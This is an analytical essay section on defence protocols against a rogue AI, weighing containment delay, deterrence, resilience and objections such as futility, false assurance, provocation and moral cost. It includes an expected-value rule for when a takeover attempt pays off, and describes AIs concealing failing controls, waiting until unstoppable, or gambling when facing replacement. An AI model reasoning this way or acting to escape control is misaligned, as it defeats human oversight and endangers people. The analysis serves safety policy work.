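A defence that eventually fails may still hold long enough for monitors to catch the AI. Suppose an AI is working on an escape, and its monitors have a 10% chance of noticing each day. If the container holds for one day, they have a 10% chance of catching the AI in time. If it holds for a week, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 52%, and if it holds for 30 days, the chance is 96%.

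Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about AIs that have already escaped. He thinks defenders could plausibly delay a permanent loss of control without stopping the AI if they first remove the easiest routes to power, although he says people often dismiss this idea as unrealistic. An AI that cannot take over power stations through their software might have to persuade the staff to help it, and risk being reported.

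However, an AI can also use the extra time. While it is contained, its computing power is limited and people can study it, so delay probably favours the defenders. After it escapes, it may use each day to copy itself and obtain more resources. A measure that slows both sides equally, such as cutting off communications that the responders also need, could leave people worse off.

The value of a delay also depends on how fast the AI improves. Barrett and Baum distinguish a soft takeoff, in which an AI improves slowly enough for people to intervene, from a hard takeoff, in which it improves too fast for that. A delay of a few days would be worth little in a hard takeoff unless people had already prepared a way to use it.

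Even in a slow-moving incident, somebody has to act on what the monitors find, as OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

### Deterrence

Good defences might also discourage an AI from trying to take control. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience makes a takeover harder to plan and its outcome harder to predict, so a system considering one may decide against it. This could only work against an adversarial AI, because accidents are not planned.

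Suppose an AI would gain *G* from a successful takeover and lose *L* if it failed and people shut it down. If it expects to gain or lose nothing by waiting, and *p* is its chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 25, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 20%. Defences that cut the chance from 30% to 15% would therefore deter it.

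Uncertainty does not necessarily deter the AI. If the AI thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the average is 30%, and by the same rule it should still try. Uncertainty deters the AI if it is cautious, or if it would lose little by waiting to learn more.

A system that expects its developers to replace it soon may be unable to wait, and Gruetzemacher warns that it might take significant risks. If it expects to lose everything anyway, *L* is close to zero, and even a tiny chance of success could justify an attempt. This is a serious weakness, because AI companies often replace their models. Storing old models instead of deleting them might help with an AI that wants to survive, but would help less with one that wants to achieve something in the world before its successor takes over.

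The threat also has to be credible. An AI might reasonably doubt that a government would cut off the electricity if doing so would cause a famine. Since resilience makes officials more willing to use drastic measures, Gruetzemacher argues that it also makes the threat more believable. Food stores could therefore help deter an AI, even though they do nothing to contain it. But a government would have to reveal enough of its plan for an AI to take it into account, without revealing details that would help the AI prepare.

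The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over humanity would be impossible to deter, an objection that Barrett and Baum cite. If he is right, deterrence can work only before an AI reaches that point. It also requires an AI that thinks ahead about being caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, and they might not have considered a national emergency plan at all.

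### Protection against people

Some defences restrict an AI where it runs, and others protect the things it might attack. The second kind works regardless of who is behind an attack. A sandbox at one company does not restrict a model running elsewhere, but a water company with good manual controls is safer from rogue AIs, criminals and hostile governments. Protecting targets would also make it harder for an AI company's leaders to use a perfectly obedient system to seize power.

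This matters most for models that anyone can download. A criminal who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model, and no central halt system can reach the criminal's computers. Officials in the European exercises faced this problem when a capable model with few safeguards became available to everyone. After such a release, protecting the likely targets is one of the few options left.

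In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for resilience partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want defences that do not depend on making every model safe or keeping dangerous ones away from people who would misuse them. They favour a broad range of measures and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

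They accept that AI could transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly it does so. They criticise people who treat superintelligence as so powerful that institutions hardly matter, a view they find among both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. They think slowing change can provide time that reformed institutions could use well.

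This argument is strongest if dangerous abilities spread gradually, giving hospitals, utilities and governments time to adapt. It is less reassuring if an AI system can act before they have adapted. Defenders would also have to protect an enormous number of targets, many of them run by organisations that have little money and no particular fear of AI. A town's water supplier, for example, may have good reason to spend its budget on repairing leaking pipes instead.

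It has also become harder to call resilience neglected. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI" and that UK searches for "AI resilience" had risen by 4,500% in a year. But the term covers much more than emergency food or manual controls, so these defences could still be short of money despite large commitments to resilience in general.

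### Benefits in ordinary disasters

Food stores and other preparations that also help in ordinary disasters can justify part of the cost of a defence protocol, even if no AI ever escapes.

Suppose a resilience programme costs $10 billion and reduces the risk from AI by as much as the protocol in the first example. It breaks even if the intermediate case has a 5% chance. If the programme also prevents $8 billion in losses from ordinary disasters, the AI benefits need to cover only the remaining $2 billion, and the break-even chance falls to 1%. Someone who is fairly sceptical about rogue AI could still support the programme.

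Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, reaches a similar conclusion. He doubts that a rogue AI will use military force to overthrow governments, but he considers poorly controlled AI, especially in military settings, a large and immediate danger. He argues that many solutions to these nearer problems would also reduce the more speculative ones, and that policymakers who dismiss talk of a takeover would be easier to persuade to act on the nearer ones.

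Preparations for storms and criminals only partly overlap with defences against a powerful AI. A government that prepared only for storms and criminals would have little reason to plan a search for dormant copies of an AI, or to decide who may shut down a cloud region. These parts of a protocol are the most likely to be missing in the intermediate case, and they need their own justification.

The backup generators and automatic rerouting that keep essential services running through a storm can also make a rogue AI harder to cut off. Planners would have to make these services robust while keeping AI facilities easy to switch off, which is difficult when hospitals depend on the same data centres.

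### Acting when success is unlikely

People who accept these arguments may still find it hard to work on something they expect to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this difficulty in an April 2022 post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The post was partly an April Fool's joke, but most of its argument was serious. It was about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the same difficulty arises with defence protocols.

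Yudkowsky thought that humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would hardly feel like progress. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes how someone who sees no decent chance of success may do nothing, even though some actions would still be better than others. People can try to avoid this by changing their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. Yudkowsky replaced the goal of survival with "dignity", which people could earn by improving humanity's odds even if they expected to lose.

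He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds earns one point:

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in chance | Gain in dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point | About 1 point |
| 50% | 67% | 17 percentage points | About 1 point |

The new scale makes a small improvement at terrible odds look as large as a big improvement at even odds, but it does not change which action is best for a given person. The logarithm of the odds rises whenever the chance of survival rises, so the plan that earns the most dignity also gives the best chance of surviving.

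The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's goal but disliked the slogan "dying with dignity", which suggested to him a terminally ill patient who had stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player can look for "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and play to make use of one if it is drawn. Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed.

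The mindset could still affect what people do, because the two slogans are meant to prevent different mistakes. Yudkowsky was worried about wishful thinking. Someone with a doubtful plan may reason that everyone is doomed unless it works, and so assume that it will. They may then do the same with the next difficulty. If each assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being true, someone who makes three independent assumptions is planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Ladish was more worried about despair, and thought people could keep hoping while being honest about the odds.

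Several readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a person who bets everything on one apparent way to survive could ruin other ways without noticing. One reader added that if the position may be less desperate than it looks, ordinary good play is usually better than a gamble. Another doubted that "play to your outs" would work as a slogan for a hundred people without shared leadership, who might get in each other's way.

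In the discussion, Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs and was working on things that an out might require. He thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A reader replied that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem, so a few people with reckless plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish took this seriously, but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly.

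Both sides of this exchange can support a defence protocol. Someone who gives the overwhelming case a 95% chance and the intermediate case 5% can prepare for the intermediate case without assuming it is the real one, as long as they count the benefit at 5% of its full value. Rehearsing a shutdown or keeping an emergency contact list is the ordinary good play that the readers recommended, because it helps in many situations and rules out few other options.

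Relying on a nuclear electromagnetic pulse is much closer to staking everything on one plan. If Vermeer's four assumptions were independent and each had a 20% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 0.16%. Using the weapon could also destroy what people needed for a better plan.

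## The case against, and the replies

A badly chosen defence, such as a nuclear pulse, could do more harm than good. Some critics object to all defence protocols, because they expect every one to fail against a superintelligence or think the effort should go elsewhere. Others worry that a protocol would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Futility

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that people could not defeat it. Yudkowsky gives a shorter version in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Engineers usually get a new kind of design to work by watching it fail and trying again. Some methods that control weaker AI systems would stop working on one far smarter than people, and the AI might conceal this until it was ready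 to act. People might not survive to try again. Hiding in the woods wouldn't help, since the AI could search everywhere with drones.

How a superintelligence arrives has little effect on whether it would win, but much more on whether defences would be useless. They would be useless only if the first serious attempt to escape control came from a system already in the overwhelming case, and that depends on how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky describes two routes to superintelligence. A research breakthrough could take AI directly to a superhuman level, which might skip the intermediate case. Alternatively, language models could become good enough at adjusting AI designs to produce a smarter AI, which would produce a smarter one still. This route passes through the intermediate case, though perhaps very quickly.

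A rogue AI might have a reason to increase its capabilities slowly. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* describes a model that decides not to design its own successor because it has the same alignment problem its developers had and can't be sure the successor would share its goals. It therefore escapes while still at roughly human level, and people face a network of agents about as capable as themselves. This scenario is plausible only if alignment is hard for the AI too, and even then a reckless AI might build the successor.

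The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also expect a long middle period. Their 2026 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, divides AI systems into low-power ones that people can reliably control, high-power ones that could reliably overpower humanity, and moderate-power ones in between. Salib and Goldstein expect moderate-power systems to dominate in the short and medium term.

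The futility argument does not need a sudden jump if hostile systems are patient. An AI in the intermediate case might behave well until nothing could stop it. If nine out of ten hostile systems in that case waited, the chance of an intermediate-case attempt in the worked example would fall from 30% to 3%, and the protocol would remove only 0.06 percentage points of risk instead of 0.6. If a successful attempt would do $10 trillion of harm, that reduction would still justify spending $1 billion on the protocol, but not $10 billion. Some hostile systems would have to act sooner, though, because developers often replace their models.

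Yudkowsky proposes a worldwide ban on developing more capable AI. Countries would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the others would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He doesn't think partial measures bring partial safety, because stopping 5% of AI research would only slightly delay the same outcome.

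Such a ban would need the same things as a defence protocol: an inventory of chips, inspectors who could spot a hidden data centre, and somebody with the authority and means to shut it down. So even someone certain that a superintelligence would be unstoppable has a reason to build part of the protocol and use it before a superintelligence exists. The objection is very strong against a plan that begins only after a superintelligence has escaped.

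### Opportunity cost

People who think a protocol would help a little may still prefer to spend money and attention on prevention. Vermeer concluded that, because the global countermeasures were weak, "it will be imperative that we never encounter such a crisis". His examples of prevention include halting AI development, alignment research and using other AI systems as guards, but he did not compare their value. He also called for more research on countermeasures, so he evidently didn't think prevention made them pointless.

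The worked example shows how much alignment research would have to achieve to match the protocol. The protocol reduces the chance that a hostile attempt succeeds from 34% to 22%, which lowers the total risk from 1.7% to 1.1%. Alignment research would do as well without any protocol if it reduced the chance of a hostile attempt from 5% to

0.011 ÷ 0.34 = 0.032, or 3.2%.

If alignment could provide the same protection for less money, it should come first. Alignment also works when an AI is too powerful to contain, whereas the protocol does nothing in that case.

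Doing both would reduce the risk to 0.032 × 0.22, or about 0.7%. But each makes the other less valuable. Alignment research removes 0.6 percentage points of risk without the protocol, and only about 0.4 with it. The best division of the money depends on how quickly returns diminish for each kind of work, which nobody knows. The two also need different people. An engineer who installs manual controls at a power station would probably not otherwise be doing alignment research, though a politician who spends a year on emergency powers has less time for anything else.

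Alignment also doesn't stop people from misusing an obedient AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that stopping an AI at the moment it tries to do harm would protect against misuse too. That would be a great advantage if anyone could do it reliably.

Another reply is that nobody knows which policy on AI development will prevail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, a RAND report (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends measures for avoiding strategic disaster whatever course development takes. The strategy is meant neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it down. A country can work on resilience while still arguing about a ban, and the work will not be wasted if the ban fails.

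### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a form of prevention that would depend on defences. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

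The limits need a measure of capability. A week earlier, Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) had reported on a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving that probability to one in five lowers its perplexity to 5.

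Perplexity is an imperfect measure of danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

A limit that worked would make a defence protocol more valuable. Suppose it reduced the chance of the overwhelming case from 10% to 2% and raised the chance of the intermediate case from 30% to 38%.

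| | No protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Limit | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The limit achieves little by itself in this example, because ordinary safeguards usually fail in the intermediate case too. It helps more when there is a protocol for the systems it has held back. And nobody can show that safeguards are adequate for the next step without having built and tested some.

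### False assurance

A protocol that makes accidents less harmful may lead developers to risk more of them. Economists call this risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the consequences.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied the effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a mathematical model of two rival states racing to deploy a new technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy the strongest version it can build. A state that knows enough can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version offers the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. Each state scores −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

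In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. What the states do depends on how likely the strongest version is to cause a disaster each time someone deploys it:

| Chance of disaster per deployment | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy their strongest version |
| About 17% to 20% | The state that is behind waits until it catches up |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and if the second state catches up, both deploy the weaker version |

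Now suppose researchers make the strongest version safer, cutting its chance of causing a disaster from 21% to 16%. Both states then deploy it straight away. If we work through the model with the figures Stafford and colleagues chose, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further safety improvements would lower it again, but even if the chance that any one deployment causes a disaster fell to 5%, the overall chance would still be about 5%, slightly higher than the original 4%.

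The effect occurs only if the states were holding back beforehand. If they were already deploying their strongest version, making it safer can only help. They are more likely to have been doing so when enmity is high, because losing is then so bad that they accept the danger. A defence protocol would therefore be most likely to backfire with developers who are currently careful. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September suggests that at least one leading company sometimes holds back.

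*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which human players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A company that had fallen behind might treat a national defence protocol as a reason to skip a test. Still, an idealised game is only weak evidence about how companies would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

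The worked example shows how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. With the protocol, a hostile attempt has a 22% chance of success. The total risk returns to its original 1.7% when the chance of a hostile attempt reaches

0.017 ÷ 0.22 = 0.077, or 7.7%.

So if developers feel protected enough to let that chance rise from 5% to more than 7.7%, everyone is worse off than with no protocol. An increase of just over half doesn't seem far-fetched in a race. A protocol that stopped every attempt in the intermediate case would break even at 17%. No protocol in this example could offset a rise beyond that, because none would help in the overwhelming case.

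Developers could also respond by building more capable systems. Suppose the chance of a hostile attempt stays at 5%, but the overwhelming case grows from 10% to 22% at the expense of the weak case. The total risk with the protocol is then

0.05 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.22) = 0.017, or 1.7%,

which again cancels the whole benefit. This might be harder to notice, because the number of incidents would not change.

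The best reply is to stop developers from counting the protocol in their favour. A regulator could require each company to show that a training run would be acceptable even without outside defences. Companies do rely on their internal safeguards in this way. In its safety case before the September escape, OpenAI assumed that monitoring would detect any model that reached the internet. Relying on a monitor may be reasonable if the company has tested it, but a national emergency plan is much harder to test. Publishing the results of failed exercises would also make false confidence less likely.

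### Harm from the defences

Some defences would hurt people even if they worked. Vermeer points out that industrial controls, finance, traffic systems and the armed forces all depend on the internet, so shutting it down without preparation would do massive economic harm and endanger people. Preparation can reduce this damage, and a protocol need not include a national shutdown.

False alarms are a larger problem for a protocol that stays in place for decades. If a successful attempt would do $10 trillion of harm, the 0.6-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $60 billion on average. Suppose a needless network shutdown costs $50 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year. Over 25 years, we would expect 1.25 such shutdowns, costing $62.5 billion, so the protocol would do more harm than good.

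Stafford and colleagues recall that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks several times during the Cold War, bringing the world close to nuclear war. People were still able to disbelieve those warnings, which is a good reason to require human approval for the most destructive measures. Small measures can be automatic. If a false alarm that pauses one training run costs $1 million, it would take 60,000 such alarms to cancel out the $60 billion benefit.

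A government could also cause a false alarm on purpose, by faking the signs of a rogue AI in the hope that a rival would shut down its own networks. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercise had great difficulty deciding who was behind an attack, so this trick might work. The government would gain less from it if the rival's first response were local and easy to reverse.

Officials might misuse shutdown powers too. Governments have cut off internet access during protests and elections, and they could use a power to halt AI systems to punish a company or silence critics who depend on its services. Courts and legislatures can guard against this, but waiting for their approval could make the response too slow. One solution is to let officials act at once and apply most of the checks afterwards. The order would lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a court renewed it, and an independent body would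 later publish the evidence. Officials could still abuse the power for a short time, such as on election day.

The defenders might also lose control of an AI they had built for defence. Suppose people have a 50% chance of losing to a rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would reduce that to 30% if it stayed under control, but has a 10% chance of becoming an equally dangerous rogue itself. Releasing it gives a total chance of disaster of

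0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, or 37%.

That is better than 50%. But if the alarm is false, releasing the hunter creates a 10% chance of disaster where there was none. The hunter is worth releasing only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 13), or about 43%.

Even keeping a hunter/killer AI in storage is dangerous, because it could be stolen. Stafford and colleagues mention that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed. A stolen hunter/killer AI could be much worse, because it would already be able to spread. This is a strong argument against building one, but not against manual controls or a better container.

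### Provocation

A threatened AI might attack first because it expects people to attack it. Salib and Goldstein describe this with a simple game between humans and AIs, in which an attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Even an ordinary shutdown or retraining counts as an attack on the AI. Higher numbers are better for the player who receives them.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
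|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. If people leave it alone, it still does better by attacking, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

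In this game, threatening to punish the AI achieves nothing. AI companies already have good reasons to switch off or retrain a model with the wrong goals, so the AI expects to lose everything whether it behaves or not. This challenges the argument that good defences would deter an AI, because deterrence works only if the AI has something to lose by misbehaving.

But the model also weakens the objection that defence protocols provoke the AI. If the AI already expects people to shut it down, publishing an emergency plan hardly changes that expectation. Most of the provocation comes from the routine replacement of AI models, which would continue without any defence protocol.

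The result also depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than having to defend, and acknowledge that other games are possible. For instance, if open conflict were worse for the AI than shutdown, it would do better to give in once it was sure that people would attack. Defences could make conflict that bad for the AI by making its attack less likely to succeed.

Salib and Goldstein also consider offering the AI something to lose, such as a right not to be deleted. People could still make it work for them, but it would get 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 it gets from a conflict. People would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get from leaving it alone. Neither side would then want to act differently.

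This peace is fragile. If people could get only 3,999 from an unopposed attack instead of 5,000, they couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, as the peace requires. The AI might also doubt that people would keep their promise. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides would gain from many small trades and would lose that income if they fought.

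Defences could make the simpler bargain work again. Suppose they reduced what the AI could expect from a conflict from 1,000 to 500. People could then offer it 750 and keep 3,249, and both sides would again prefer peace. This would take both deterrence and concessions. The best defences for this purpose make an attack less rewarding without making it easier for people to strike first. Manual controls at a power station do that, but a secret weapon for destroying AI systems might make a concession harder to believe.

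Giving an AI property rights could also undermine containment, since an AI that can legally buy computing power has less need to steal it. Only an AI that weighs its long-term prospects can be provoked or deterred.

### Moral cost

If an AI can be wronged, people need to justify confining or deleting it. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observe that many safety measures, including constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration and killing, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or other animals. They conclude that protecting people from AI is in moderately strong tension with protecting AI from people.

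A defence protocol confines the system, deceives it with disguised tests, monitors its reasoning, and may delete it. Nobody knows whether any existing AI has experiences or interests that would make this wrong. The number of systems affected could be very large, since a single hacking test at OpenAI involved tens of thousands of agents.

Uncertainty about an AI's moral status does not rule out containing it. People accept quarantine for someone with a dangerous infection, even though the patient has done nothing wrong and certainly has interests. But they expect the quarantine to be necessary and no harsher than it has to be. The same standard would allow a company to isolate an AI that might be dangerous. It would also give the company a reason not to distress or delete the AI if there is a safe alternative.

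One alternative to deleting a system is to store its weights, as OpenAI did after the July attack. People could run the model again if they later decided that they had wronged it, and investigators could study it in the meantime. This may not be enough, because ending an individual agent's run might matter morally even if the weights survive. Someone could also steal the stored weights. An organisation could reduce that risk by encrypting the copy, keeping it offline and dividing the key among several people, but deletion might still be justified for an extremely dangerous system.

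Failing to contain an AI could also be bad for other AIs. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* discusses the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. For example, a rogue system seeking more computing power might delete or exploit other systems without regard for their interests. People who care about AI welfare therefore have their own reason to support some defences.

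### Which defences each objection affects

Futility, opportunity cost and false assurance can count against any defence protocol. The other objections depend on what is in it.

| Objection | What it counts against | When it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Futility | All protocols | Dangerous systems spend a long time in the intermediate case |
| Opportunity cost | All protocols | The work is cheap, or uses people and money that prevention could not use |
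| False assurance | All protocols that developers rely on | Developers must justify their risks without counting the protocol |
| Harm from the defences | Mainly large shutdowns, broad emergency powers and defensive AI | The measure is local and easy to reverse |
| Provocation | Mainly measures for disabling or destroying an AI | The AI expects the same treatment anyway, or has something to gain from peace |
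| Moral cost | Confinement, deception, surveillance and deletion | The measure protects a target and leaves the AI alone |

All six objections apply to a hunter/killer AI. Manual controls at a water plant largely avoid the last three, because they threaten no AI and using them by mistake would do little harm. They could still be a poor use of money, and they would not stop a superintelligence that could attack another way. An isolated test environment falls between the two. It raises the moral question and slows research, but a false alarm there would not cut off anyone's electricity.
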